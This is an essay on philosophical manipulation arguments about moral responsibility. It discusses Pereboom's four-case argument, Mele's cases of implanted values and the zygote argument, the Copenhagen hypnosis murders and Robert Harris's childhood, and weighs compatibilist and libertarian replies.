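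The final case also differs from the earlier ones because Plum has only the desire. In the earlier cases he has learned something, or thinks he has, and can ask whether it is a good reason to kill. How much he is to blame in those cases depends on what he thinks he has learned. If he believes that White is about to poison a school, the false memory gives him much the same excuse as a delusion would, but if he believes only that she has insulted him, it gives him almost none. The same is true when someone is deceived by an ordinary lie.

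Moore replies to Sekatskaya that a person isn't responsible if forces beyond his control completely cause him to act. On this test, Plum may be responsible after talking to his colleague, but only if the conversation left open what he would do. The test is clear, but it is exactly what compatibilists deny. Anyone who accepts it will also excuse the disappointed football fan if the defeat and his brain determined what he did, and won't need thought experiments about arms and neurons to reach that conclusion.

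Determinism doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for people's reluctance to blame Plum. Suppose the button left a tiny chance that he would faint before he decided. De Marco and Cyr note that the victims in such cases still don't seem responsible, although nothing determined what they did. Philosophers have also described undetermined cases in which the victim could have chosen differently, given the same past and laws of nature. If these victims aren't responsible, libertarians have to explain why, just as compatibilists do. A sceptic like Pereboom can welcome the result, since he doesn't think chance would make Plum responsible either.

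Plum may be partly to blame. De Marco and Cyr describe a proposal by Martin Montminy and Daniel Tinney that the button reduces his blame because it makes it harder for him to do the right thing. In most situations close to his actual one where he could kill for personal gain, he would. The proposal resembles Coates and Swenson's measure, except that it counts situations.

Difficulty doesn't excuse a man who finds it hard to act decently because he is selfish. The button did make Plum selfish, but only while its effect lasted, so his selfishness is weak evidence of his character, like the schoolteacher's urges, which came and went with his tumour. The football fan's bad mood also passes, but it leaves him perfectly able to refrain from murder. If he kills someone over a lost match, he must have been close to doing it already. On this view, whether the influence is the button, Jenni's pill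 or a bad day, responsibility depends on how far it moved the person from what they would otherwise have done, and how hard it made it for them to stop.

### The Copenhagen hypnosis murders

Nobody has ever had a device like the neuroscientists' button. The nearest real case is probably one in which a court accepted that hypnosis had a similar effect.

On the morning of 29 March 1951, Palle Hardrup, aged 28, walked into a bank in Copenhagen wearing overalls and ski goggles. He fired into the ceiling and told the staff to fill his bag with money. When the cashier hesitated for a few seconds, Hardrup shot and killed him, and then shot and killed the manager. He cycled to a nearby street, sat down on a staircase and calmly let the police arrest him. Hardrup told the police that a guardian spirit had made him do it, and the psychiatrist Max Schmidt diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. Lindblad discusses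 the case with Frederik Strand, the head of the Danish Police Museum, in *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast from the National Museum of Denmark.

The bicycle belonged to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, an older man who had shared a cell with Hardrup while both were in prison for serving the German occupiers during the war. They had spent their nights there practising yoga and hypnotising each other. After their release they tried to start a political party. Early in 1952 Hardrup changed his story and said the guardian spirit was really Nielsen. A new psychiatric report dropped the diagnosis of schizophrenia and concluded that he had been under Nielsen's influence, including hypnosis, when he robbed the bank.

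In 1954 the court gave Nielsen a life sentence and Hardrup indefinite detention, and Denmark's Supreme Court later upheld Nielsen's sentence. Nielsen complained to the European human rights bodies in Strasbourg. The Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961) records that the Danish courts had imprisoned him for planning and instigating the crimes "by various means including hypnosis". The committee found no violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, but it had to decide only whether his trial was fair, not whether one man can hypnotise another into murder. Both men left prison in 1967.

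The evidence that Nielsen controlled Hardrup was weak. Some forty prisoners and guards described the hold he had over the younger man in prison, but that was years before the murders. Hardrup accused him only after months in custody, and had an obvious motive for doing so. He also claimed that crosses painted around the police headquarters could still put him into a trance. The authorities took this seriously enough to place policemen between the two men at the trial to stop them making eye contact. Psychiatrists showed that Hardrup was easy to hypnotise, but to support the verdict they would have needed to show that a hypnotist could make him kill people hours later without being there.

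Nobody could ethically run that experiment, and safer ones are hard to interpret. In 1965 the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans found that hypnotised volunteers would throw what they believed was acid at an assistant when told to. Volunteers who were only pretending to be hypnotised would do the same, probably because they trusted the experimenters not to let anyone get hurt.

Paul Reiter, the psychiatrist whose theory the court relied on, had believed for years that hypnosis could lead people into crime. Yet even he thought that a hypnotised person will act out of character only if the act seems morally justified to him, and that Nielsen had gradually brought Hardrup to see the killings that way. If that is right, Hardrup was more like a recruit won over by a fanatic than a man whose arm somebody else moves. We do blame such recruits, though perhaps less if someone has worked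 on them night after night in a cell.

Nielsen's guilt doesn't depend on hypnosis. He admitted hypnotising Hardrup in prison but denied having the power to make him rob a bank. He accepted that he might be morally responsible, because he had told Hardrup that their party needed money. If he also planned the robbery, as the court found, he was to blame in the same way as Billy was for sending Gayle.

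Strand doubts that Hardrup was the innocent instrument he appeared to be at the trial. Hardrup had served in the Danish auxiliary police that worked for the Germans, and he had been in gunfights before. Strand thinks Hardrup had spent his life looking for something to believe in, was probably unstable, and robbed the bank to pay for the party. On that account, Nielsen gave him a cause and told him what it needed, and Hardrup chose to commit the armed robbery.

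## The woman given a killer's values overnight

Nobody can tell how much of Palle Hardrup's willingness to kill came from Bjørn Nielsen. The American philosopher Alfred Mele avoids that uncertainty in two invented cases from his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019), which De Marco and Cyr quote.

Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but he had reservations about it. He freely set out to get rid of these reservations, and he succeeded. In one version of the story, he hardened his heart by doing a series of cruel things. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

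When Sally went to bed last night, she was one of the kindest people alive, and her character ruled out even a desire to do anyone serious harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists who had worked out what drives Chuck erased her competing values and implanted his. They left her memory alone, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. She thinks it over and judges, correctly, that the desire fits everything she now values. She sees no good reason to hold back if she can get away with it, and that afternoon she kills him.

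Sally has none of the excuses that helped Calocane or Erdemović. She isn't deluded and nobody has threatened her. Plum's selfishness lasted only as long as the button's effect, but Sally's new values are permanent. She reasons as well as Chuck and approves of her desires as fully as he does. Yet many people, including Mele, blame Chuck and excuse Sally. If they are right, two people can be alike in everything that seems to matter when they kill, and only one may be to blame because of how each came to be that way.

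Historical theories are those on which a person's past can make this difference, while on present-structure theories only the state of the person's mind at about the time of the act counts.

### Frankfurt's answer

Frankfurt held a present-structure theory. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, quotes him as saying that when a person wholeheartedly does what he wants, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added that the person's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of his mind. This condition might excuse someone with a single stray urge to kill, but it doesn't excuse Sally, because the psychologists removed whatever would have clashed with her new values. Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what it led her to do. His reason was that circumstances we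 don't control shape all of us.

This is a good reply to anyone who excuses Sally merely because she didn't choose her values, since Chuck didn't choose his early taste for cruelty either. But it shows only that people aren't excused just because their values have causes outside their control. Some of those causes might still excuse people even if others don't.

John Martin Fischer offers another explanation of why people excuse Sally. He thinks they are noticing her loss of autonomy, but that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. The psychologists did her a terrible wrong by taking over the direction of her life, and people naturally pity her. But they can pity her and still blame her, as they often do with murderers who had dreadful childhoods. George's sister, once she knew what had happened that night, would probably find it hard to resent Sally, and pity alone doesn't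 explain that.

One can also excuse Sally without mentioning her past. Nelkin and the philosopher Ann Whittle think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Sally has lost this ability, since nothing she now values counts against murder. Chuck may have lost it too, but he gave it up freely, so he is to blame in the way a drunk driver is.

Mele tests this idea by reversing the story. Wenzel's review of the book, *Manipulated Agents*, describes the two versions, which Mele calls One Bad Day and One Good Day. On the good day the psychologists give Chuck Sally's values, and he does charitable things that would have been unthinkable for him the day before. Nelkin and Whittle think he deserves praise because he does the right thing for the right reasons. Mele thinks he deserves none, and Wenzel agrees. If they are right, the past matters in both versions,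 and the lost ability can't be the whole explanation. The good day is harder to judge, though, because people may reasonably be quicker to thank Chuck than to condemn Sally, given that undeserved blame wrongs someone and undeserved praise doesn't.

### Going around her judgment

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is historical because it holds a person responsible only if she has taken ownership of the process that produces her acts. Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells one of their examples, in which Judith punches her best friend after a scientist secretly gives her a very strong desire to do it. She could have resisted the desire, but Fischer and Ravizza still excuse her because she knew nothing about the scientist and so never took responsibility for what they call the "manipulation mechanism".

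They would excuse Sally for the same reason, but it isn't clear that she acts from a new mechanism. She deliberates about killing George, and she took responsibility for her deliberating long ago. One could count deliberation with implanted values as a different mechanism from deliberation with her old ones. But then the theory has no obvious explanation for why a new parent's deliberation doesn't also count as a new mechanism.

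Mele has a different objection to the requirement that people base their view of themselves on evidence. Phil is a kind man who has come to believe, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant in him the belief that he does. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. He didn't get his new view of himself from evidence about his past conduct, but few people would say he therefore deserves no credit for the morning's work.

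Mele's own requirement is weaker, since it only rules out a certain kind of past. He stops short of requiring a responsible person to have a particular kind of past because of imaginary beings like Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values she can give up. Mele doesn't know whether such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for her first action despite having no past.

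On Mele's view, a person isn't responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until the manipulators got to her, her values ruled out even wanting to do that kind of thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, without her consent and through no fault of hers, manipulation suddenly and radically changed her values, so that the act attracted her.
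4. As a result, either she can't bring herself to do anything else, or she can do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave her.

The inability in the last clause is the kind Martin Luther supposedly claimed when he said he could do no other. His mind was working properly, but he saw nothing else as worth doing.

Views like Mele's are called bypassing views. People can examine their values, endorse them, and keep or gradually drop them. Chuck used these capacities when he made himself crueller, but the psychologists bypassed Sally's. She would never have agreed to the change if they had asked her.

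Bypassing happens to everyone, so it can't always be an excuse. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but has a few moderate urges a day and occasionally gives in. If someone secretly flashes messages at him that produce about one more such urge a day, and he gives in to these about one time in twenty, it would be silly to excuse him for the snacks that the messages made him want and blame him for the others. Mele's condition covers Sally but not Carl because she has nothing of her own left to resist with, while he still has his resolution and all his other values.

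The clause about being responsible for her old values is more puzzling, because Sally would surely have as good an excuse if she had always been kind without having to work at it. Mele can agree, since he claims only that the four clauses together are enough for an excuse, not that every excuse of this sort needs all four. But then her excuse can't depend on her having earned the character she lost. A better explanation may be that the murder shows nothing about how Sally regarded other people when her regard for them was up to her.

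### The electrical storm

Natalie was just as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passed over her house while she slept and changed her in the same way. She woke up, deliberated much as Sally did, and killed her neighbour.

Like the stray field in Plum's case, the storm is a problem for anyone who thinks Sally is excused because other people used her. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss several such theories. Gideon Yaffe compares two children confined in a dark room, one by a monarch's agent to make him docile and the other by bad luck. If the monarch's victim started to become less docile, his captor would push him back on course, so fewer lives are open to him than to the unlucky child. Robyn Repko Waller thinks a person deserves less blame if someone else intended the act and intervened to bring it about. Oisín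 Deery and Eddy Nahmias ask whether the victim's own decision is the causal source of the act. If a manipulator is powerful enough to foresee and allow for anything that might interfere, the act depends more reliably on her decision than on the victim's.

None of these accounts excuses Natalie, and some of their defenders accept that. But it would be hard to explain to Natalie why she should go to prison when Sally shouldn't.

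De Marco and Cyr also describe cases in which a manipulator's plan goes wrong. In one, a second neighbour, Henry, sees Sally getting rid of George's body, so she kills him as well. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this. On Waller's account, Sally is less to blame for killing George than for killing Henry, a difference that seems arbitrary. In another case, the psychologists go to the wrong address and change Sally by mistake.

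The theory still seems wrong if we loosen it so that Sally is less to blame the better her act fits what the manipulators wanted. Suppose they wanted her to bake her neighbour a pie but botched the operation so badly that she killed him instead. Her act doesn't fit their plan at all, yet she seems no more to blame than if they had wanted her to kill him.

In another case, a beginner tries to turn a sweet woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds by pure luck. Most of his later patients die on the table, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Because he was unskilled, Nelida's murder of her neighbour depends more reliably on her own decision than on his. On Deery and Nahmias's account she is therefore the source of the act, although what happened to her was as bad as what happened to Sally.

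Xiaofei Liu draws the opposite lesson from cases without a manipulator. In his version, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that shape his character and thoughts. They are sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. Plum thinks like an ordinary person, and he kills White. Liu argues that, if determinism is true, natural causes have shaped everyone like this, so Plum is as responsible as anyone else. A bypassing theorist who excuses him must excuse everyone, and so give up compatibilism.

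In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) replies that Liu hasn't told us enough about the signals. If they turn a gentle Plum into a murderer one night, he is like Natalie, and Mele's condition excuses him. Most people haven't been changed like that, even in a deterministic world, so excusing him doesn't mean excusing them. If the signals only nudge him from time to time, he is like Carl, and Mele's condition doesn't excuse him.

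De Marco's reply seems right. Sally has an excuse because of what the psychologists did to her mind, and the storm did the same to Natalie's mind.

### Converts, parents and patients

If an unchosen change of values excuses people, it ought to excuse some real people too. Cyr's *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck* quotes examples from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Some people who never wanted a child begin to value parenthood the moment theirs is born. Others gain or lose a religion through extreme loneliness and pain, or turn from partying to hard work and put the change down to age. They didn't reason their way to their new values. But a reluctant father deserves some credit for getting up at three in the morning for his baby on its first night home, and some blame if he neglects his older child that week.

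Such changes are rarely as complete as Sally's. The father still has his friendships, his sense of fairness and his dislike of cruelty. If his love for the baby tempted him to steal from a neighbour, he could resist by drawing on values he held long before the birth, so he doesn't meet Mele's fourth clause. He probably doesn't meet the first either, since not wanting children is different from having a character that rules out loving one.

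Religious conversion can come closer. A gentle atheist might come out of one night of despair certain that God wants unbelievers dead, and kill one the next day. People would suspect that he was ill, because ordinary converts don't change so completely or so fast. Many cases are possible between the new father and this man, and there may be no sharp point at which a change becomes large enough to excuse what someone does. If so, Mele's four clauses describe only the extreme, and people nearer the middle may have a partial excuse.

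Brain disease is probably the closest real-life parallel to Natalie's storm. Frontotemporal dementia, which destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain, can make a considerate person callous within a year or two, whatever the person thinks of the change. But the storm altered only Natalie's values, and she can still make plans, control herself and anticipate how others will react. A disease that destroys someone's concern for other people usually damages her judgment or self-control as well. The schoolteacher with the tumour had lost his self-control, so he would have an excuse even if a change of values were never an excuse. Cases like his therefore give only limited support for excusing Natalie.

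They do cast doubt on Mele's word "suddenly". Someone changed by dementia over two years has no more say in it than someone changed by a storm overnight. The speed matters only because a person who changes slowly may have time to notice and do something about it. A patient who realised early that she was becoming dangerous might be to blame for keeping her gun.

### Is she still Sally?

Perhaps the woman who killed George isn't Sally, and so Sally isn't to blame. Arpaly, Benjamin Matheson and Manuel Vargas have raised worries about personal identity in cases like hers. Mele, and Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers, have argued that a person can survive such a change.

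She has the same body and memories, and her new desire surprises her because she remembers never having had one like it. A person who had just come into existence would need false memories to be surprised in this way. In real life, people also remain the same person through very large changes of character. A wife may say her husband is no longer the man she married, but he still owes his debts.

Suppose, though, that the operation did destroy Sally and create someone new. Then Sally didn't kill George, and there is nothing to excuse her for, but we still have to ask whether the new woman is to blame for killing him. She would be rather like the beings that Mele calls minutelings. In his thought experiment, scientists grow a human body that has never been conscious, give it a copy of a normal person's mind, and let it live for one minute, just long enough to make a moral decision. Mele says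 he is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for that decision.

Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could have said that Sally was "not herself" that day and so didn't really identify with her desire. This is a looser idea than saying she was a different person, and it seems closer to the truth. If the psychologists gave Sally her old values back that evening, she would be horrified to remember what she had done, and it would be cruel to punish her for it, whereas Chuck would still deserve blame for killing Don even if he had a change of heart that evening. But Frankfurt couldn't easily accept Wenzel's suggestion. To say that Sally wasn't herself, we have to compare the woman who killed George with the woman who went to bed the night before, and that makes her past matter.

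### Slightly to blame

Some philosophers think that Sally is to blame but try to make this easier to accept. Michael McKenna has suggested on behalf of present-structure theories that a manipulated person is just as responsible for what she does as an ordinary person, but is responsible for fewer things. On this view, Chuck is to blame both for killing Don and for making himself a killer, whereas Sally is to blame only for killing George. But people who excuse Sally don't usually feel that she is fully to blame for George's murder and innocent only of making herself a killer.

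Cyr proposes that Sally is less responsible for the murder itself. He starts from constitutive luck, Thomas Nagel's term for luck in being the kind of person one is. If a person is ever responsible for anything, there must be a first act for which he was responsible, probably in childhood. He can't have been responsible for the character he had then, because that would have required an earlier responsible act. So people can be responsible for acts that come from a character they have wholly by luck. Sally has her new character wholly by luck, so she can be responsible too.

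Children are less capable than adults, and insulting a classmate is less serious than murder. Cyr answers that Sally's greater abilities can hardly make her *less* responsible than a child, and that we can compare cases in which the acts are the same. Suppose little Tony is kind to his sister, and this is the first thing he has ever been responsible for. Little Anton does exactly the same, but someone has just given him Tony's values. Cyr can't see why Tony would be responsible and Anton not.

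This is a strong objection to Fischer and Ravizza, who need Anton to have taken ownership of his way of thinking. It is weaker against Mele, because Anton doesn't meet the first two clauses of Mele's condition. Unlike Sally, he had no character settled over many years for anyone to overthrow. Cyr replies that converts lose such a character too and are still responsible, but most converts, like the new father, keep much of what they had. Mele also answers Cyr directly in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020), maintaining that the argument fails.

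Cyr concludes that history can't remove responsibility by itself but can reduce it, so Sally is only slightly responsible, like a small child. This is much easier to accept than Frankfurt's answer. But slight responsibility for a murder can still mean a lot of blame. If Sally were a twentieth as responsible as Chuck, Nozick's formula would give her 5 for a murder with an H of 100, against 1 for a shoplifter with no excuse. That won't satisfy people who think she deserves no punishment. The proposal seems to suit partial cases better, such as a convert who has lost many but not all of his old values.

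### Paru's undetermined choice

Determinism has played little part so far. According to Wenzel, Robert Kane argued in the 1980s that compatibilists can't rule out one person secretly controlling another's will, and that such control is impossible if choices are undetermined. Mele's next case is meant to refute the second claim.

Paru was as sweet as Sally until manipulators changed her in much the same way. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Until the moment of choice, the past and the laws of nature leave it open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She chooses to kill Peter and does so.

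Many people who excuse Sally also excuse Paru. The undetermined part of the story affects only which twin Paru attacks, or whether she faints first. Paru had no more say than Sally over becoming someone who wants to kill her neighbours. So if Sally differs from ordinary people in lacking undetermined choice, it is odd that giving it to Paru makes so little difference.

A libertarian can object that Paru's options were too limited, since she could never have decided to spare both twins. Matt King's version avoids this objection by replacing Kane's businesswoman with a woman called Beth. Beth has never been very ambitious or gone out of her way to help people. Then manipulators give her the strong, conflicting values of her colleague Ann. When Beth sees the assault, she is torn, as Kane requires, and nothing determines whether she will stop to help.

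King uses this case to challenge incompatibilists on cases like Sally's. If they excuse Sally because of something peculiar to manipulation, her excuse doesn't extend to ordinary determined people. If they excuse her because nobody is the true source of a determined act, they assume what they set out to prove. If they rely only on the intuition that she isn't responsible, they should give equal weight to the same intuition about the manipulated Beth, and conclude that undetermined choice isn't enough for responsibility either.

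Cyr thinks King's parallel argument fails as it stands. The manipulators gave Beth an inner conflict but didn't make her likely to do one thing rather than the other, so it isn't clear that they manipulated her into anything. Kane also requires a person to have control over each of her competing efforts, which he compares to Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. But Beth's efforts come from implanted values that she hasn't yet made her own.

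The larger problem is the step from Beth to everybody else. In a deterministic world, factors beyond people's control settle what they all do, whether or not they have been manipulated. Ordinary people in an undetermined world have nothing comparable in common with Beth. They too begin with values they didn't choose, but they can reflect on them later, and nothing guarantees how that will turn out. King's argument also doesn't affect sceptics like Pereboom, who already reject libertarianism.

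Cyr thinks a more modest argument survives, aimed at one libertarian theory at a time. In his version of the case, the manipulators give Ann's ways of thinking to Beth and let her make them her own by acting on them over time. They stand ready to knock her out if she ever acts differently from Ann, but never need to. One day she sees a mugging and hurries on to her committee work, as they had hoped. She meets all Kane's conditions for responsibility, yet anyone who excused the original Beth will probably want to excuse her too.

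Other attempts are less convincing. Haji and Cuypers imagine a neurologist who turns Jenny, a painter, into the psychological twin of a computer hacker, after which she robs a bank in Brussels online. Libertarians whose theories include a person's history can excuse her just as Mele excuses Sally. In *How to Manipulate an Incompatibilistically Free Agent* (2012), Roger Clarke tries a less direct method. Brown wants Smith to buy eggs from caged hens. Whenever she freely picks better eggs, he wipes her memory and makes her choose again, until she picks the caged-hen eggs. Cyr, in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, replies that Brown never changes Smith's values. She might have picked the caged-hen eggs the first time, and then he would have done nothing. The case seems to be another form of the luck objection to libertarianism.

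Cyr describes a case meant to challenge every libertarian theory at once. In an undetermined world, a goddess designs a man before his birth and steers him towards one particular act, for instance by making him ill on the night he would have met the love of his life. She would destroy him if he ever departed from her plan. Cyr builds in whatever Kane's theory, O'Connor's agent causation and Carl Ginet's non-causal theory require. Cyr doesn't think the man lacks responsibility, but argues that if manipulation is a problem for compatibilists, it is a problem for everyone who believes in responsibility.

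Libertarians might answer that Cyr's man, unlike Sally, could have done otherwise. Cyr replies that the objection to compatibilism is then just that determinism removes alternatives, and manipulation adds nothing to it. Neal Tognazzini gives a better answer by accepting the part of King's dilemma about sources. He thinks libertarians can fairly use manipulated people to show that responsibility requires being the source of one's acts, and then ask whether determined people meet this requirement. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether the manipulators are certain to succeed, because someone whose acts another person has made 99 per cent likely is still at that person's mercy. A libertarian can therefore excuse Paru and Sally for the same reason. But a compatibilist can agree that neither of them is the source of her act, and say that this is because of what happened to their values overnight.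 To win the argument, the libertarian needs a further reason to think that someone with an ordinary, determined past isn't the source of their acts either.

Gerald Harrison replies in *Modest libertarianism and clandestine control* that agent-causal theories are not open to this kind of manipulation. He adds that compatibilists can't point to a relevant difference between those theories and more modest libertarian ones, so they have no grounds for thinking the modest ones are vulnerable either. If Paru herself, and not any earlier event, caused her choice, it seems that the manipulators didn't make it for her. But they did ensure that she would see a neighbour's death as worth choosing. A libertarian who thinks she is to blame anyway, because the final choice was hers, takes the same hard line that Frankfurt took about Sally.

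## The killer designed before birth and the ordinary determined killer

Many philosophers excuse Sally and Paru because manipulators overthrew their kind characters. Another of Mele's cases involves no such overthrow. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state. She works out that if she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a particular way inside a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates the zygote and doesn't interfere again.

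Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled. He thinks over what to do, judges that a certain act is best, and does it, just as Diana foresaw. Mele doesn't specify the act, but in a version by the philosopher Patrick Todd, Ernie kills a man for selfish reasons. Is Ernie to blame?

Schlosser's *Manipulation and the zygote argument* explains how Mele extends his argument from Ernie to everyone else. Mele imagines a deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in the usual way and develops into a man who thinks and acts exactly as Ernie does. Neither man had any say in how his zygote came to exist, so if Ernie isn't responsible for the killing, it is hard to see how his double could be. If determinism is true, every hired killer is in the double's position.

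Mele's explanation of Sally's excuse doesn't apply to Ernie, who never had any other values and whose capacities developed normally. Mele is undecided. According to Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Mele doesn't share the intuition that Ernie isn't responsible, but the argument is part of why he doesn't endorse compatibilism.

### Plum leaves the laboratory

Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in stages. His Case 1 is Plum with the neuroscientists' button. Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, quote the three cases that follow it:

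- In Case 2, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They intend this to make him decide to kill White in the circumstances he now faces.
- In Case 3, Plum's community trains him to be just as selfish, and finishes the job before he is able to resist.
- In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

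In every case, Plum is equally selfish, the same events happen in his brain when he decides, and he passes the same compatibilist tests.

Pereboom then asks which difference between neighbouring cases could make Plum responsible. Letting years pass between the scientists' work and the murder doesn't seem to. Nor does replacing the scientists with parents and teachers, if he was equally unable to stop them. The main difference between Cases 3 and 4 is that in Case 4 everybody's acts have such causes. So it seems that anyone who excuses Plum in the laboratory must also excuse an ordinary determined killer.

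Arguments of this kind have a general form:

1. A person whom someone has manipulated into a wrong act isn't responsible for it, even though he meets every condition that compatibilists set.
2. He doesn't differ, in any way that matters to responsibility, from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world aren't responsible for what they do.

Pereboom's own version adds a claim about *why* Plum isn't responsible. He was answering William Lycan, who thought that manipulated people lack responsibility because they are someone else's puppets, though Lycan admitted that it looked somewhat ad hoc to write this into a theory. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, quotes the answer. Suppose that a machine which came into being by chance, with no designer, did to Plum what the neuroscientists did. He would be nobody's puppet, but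 he would seem no more to blame. Pereboom therefore argues:

1. Plum isn't responsible in Cases 1, 2 and 3.
2. The best explanation is that a deterministic process going back to factors beyond his control produced his decision.
3. A process of that sort also produced his decision in Case 4.
4. So he isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and nor is anyone else whose acts come about in this way.

Matheson thinks that Pereboom doesn't need the explanation, because once the machine case shows that manipulation by another agent makes no difference, the verdict on the laboratory cases also applies to Case 4. But the machine case helps Pereboom less the earlier the machine acts. If the machine suddenly changes how the adult Plum reasons, compatibilists can excuse him because it disrupted a working mind. If it only sets his temperament before birth, it does roughly what genes do, and it is no longer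 obvious that he has an excuse.

### Robert Harris's childhood

In 1978 Robert Harris shot two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego because he wanted their car for a bank robbery. Afterwards he ate their unfinished hamburgers. Gary Watson discussed the case in a 1987 essay that drew on a newspaper's account of Harris's childhood. His father was violent, and his mother pushed or kicked him away when he tried to touch her. A sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the children, a boy who cried when Bambi's mother died. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison, where other inmates raped him.

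People who learn this tend to feel sorry for Harris as a child but are still appalled by what he became. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, reports that Watson suggested an incompatibilist explanation of these mixed feelings. On that explanation, learning about Harris's childhood makes people notice the causes that made him what he was, and other murderers' acts have such causes too, though they are less obvious.

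Compatibilists can explain the feelings differently. A childhood like that may have destroyed Harris's ability to care about other people's suffering, which would put him close to JoJo, the dictator's son. Plum in Case 3 can still grasp and act on moral reasons, so Harris is a real-life Plum only if he still could too. Harris also had eight brothers and sisters, most of whom led fairly peaceful lives, so the home alone didn't make him a murderer. This doesn't refute determinism, since each of them had different genes and experiences.

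McKenna describes a woman called Ann, who watched a parent die slowly when chemotherapy was new and barbaric. She grew up convinced that nobody should waste life, and she regards this past as a source of her freedom. Most people would give her credit for how she lives, although she no more chose her childhood than Harris chose his. Pereboom accepts that most people would react this way and counts it against his view, but he says we can still celebrate what Ann has achieved. If people hesitate over Harris and not over Ann, though, determinism can't easily be the reason, because causes beyond their control shaped them both. The reason seems more likely to be that his childhood damaged him and hers didn't.

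### Starting from the ordinary killer

McKenna thinks compatibilists waste their time looking for differences between Plum and an ordinary killer, because an incompatibilist can usually rewrite the story to remove them. He advises compatibilists to revise the story themselves so that Plum meets all their conditions, and then to deny that he is clearly not responsible.

To make this easier to accept, he goes through Pereboom's cases backwards. Plum in Case 4 is an ordinary person. He had a normal moral education, and he can resent an insult, feel grateful for help, and be either horrified by what he did to White or proud of it. Someone undecided about determinism shouldn't begin by assuming either that he is responsible or that he isn't. If no relevant difference separates neighbouring cases, as Pereboom insists, she should be just as unsure about the trained Plum, the programmed Plum and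 the Plum with the button. That casts doubt on Pereboom's starting premise that manipulated people lack responsibility.

Pereboom replied in 2008 that McKenna had the wrong kind of doubt in mind. Someone convinced that no further inquiry could settle the matter would stay undecided about every case. But an open-minded person is still looking for an answer, and a similar case with a clearer answer may help her find it. If she finds it obvious that Plum in the laboratory isn't responsible, she should conclude that he isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

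McKenna agrees that the laboratory cases should make her less confident that determined people are responsible, perhaps even after she has thought about Ann. To use invented numbers, her confidence might start at 50 per cent, drop to 25 when she hears about the neuroscientists, and rise to 35 when she hears about Ann. But he thinks philosophers should give less weight to reactions to outlandish stories, because people learned to talk about responsibility among ordinary people shaped by their genes and families, and their judgments become less reliable the further a story gets from ordinary life.

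That is a fair warning about Case 1, but it doesn't clearly favour compatibilism. When people blame a hired killer, they rarely think that the past had already settled his every act. Pereboom quotes Spinoza's claim that men think themselves free because they don't know the causes of their desires. If Spinoza was right, our ordinary confidence in blaming people is poor evidence about what they would deserve in a deterministic world.

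McKenna claims only that Pereboom hasn't shown Plum to be blameless. That is enough to resist Pereboom's argument, but a state should presumably be surer that a man is blameworthy before it locks him up for twenty years because he deserves it.

### Does the designer make the difference?

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says that Fischer treats Cases 1 and 2 differently. Fischer thinks that Plum doesn't own the mechanism that produces his decision in Case 1, because the scientists interfere with it directly by pressing a button. In Case 2 the scientists programmed Plum at the start of his life, and Fischer thinks he can be responsible despite that. So Fischer takes the soft line on Case 1 and the hard line on Case 2.

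Schlosser, by contrast, excuses Ernie but not his double. To make Ernie do what she wants, Diana has to fit his zygote and his circumstances to each other so that they interact at every step as she plans. Designing the zygote alone wouldn't be enough, since thirty years of events will act on him as he grows. Nobody arranges ordinary people's zygotes and circumstances this way, even in a deterministic world.

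Schlosser supports this with the case of Eduard, whose conception and upbringing Diana did not arrange. If she only arranges an occasion on which he will break a promise, he is as responsible as if it had arisen by chance, because the occasion just brings out a character he already has. But if she had also arranged every circumstance that formed his character, and every circumstance in which he later changed it, Schlosser thinks he would not be responsible.

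The difficulty is that Ernie's double has the same zygote and lives through the same circumstances, though nobody planned it. It would be odd if one man deserved prison and the other didn't because of what a goddess intended before either was born. Schlosser proposes that compatibilists add a condition to exclude Diana's kind of control, and says this wouldn't be ad hoc because everyone already agrees that manipulation tends to excuse. But manipulation usually excuses people because of what it does to their minds, as it did to Sally's, whereas Diana did nothing to Ernie's mind beyond bringing it into existence.

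Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, object that Diana's plan is impossible in a world with laws like ours, because determinism doesn't imply that anyone could predict the future perfectly. The objection may not matter much, because Plum seemed no more responsible when the button left a tiny chance of failure.

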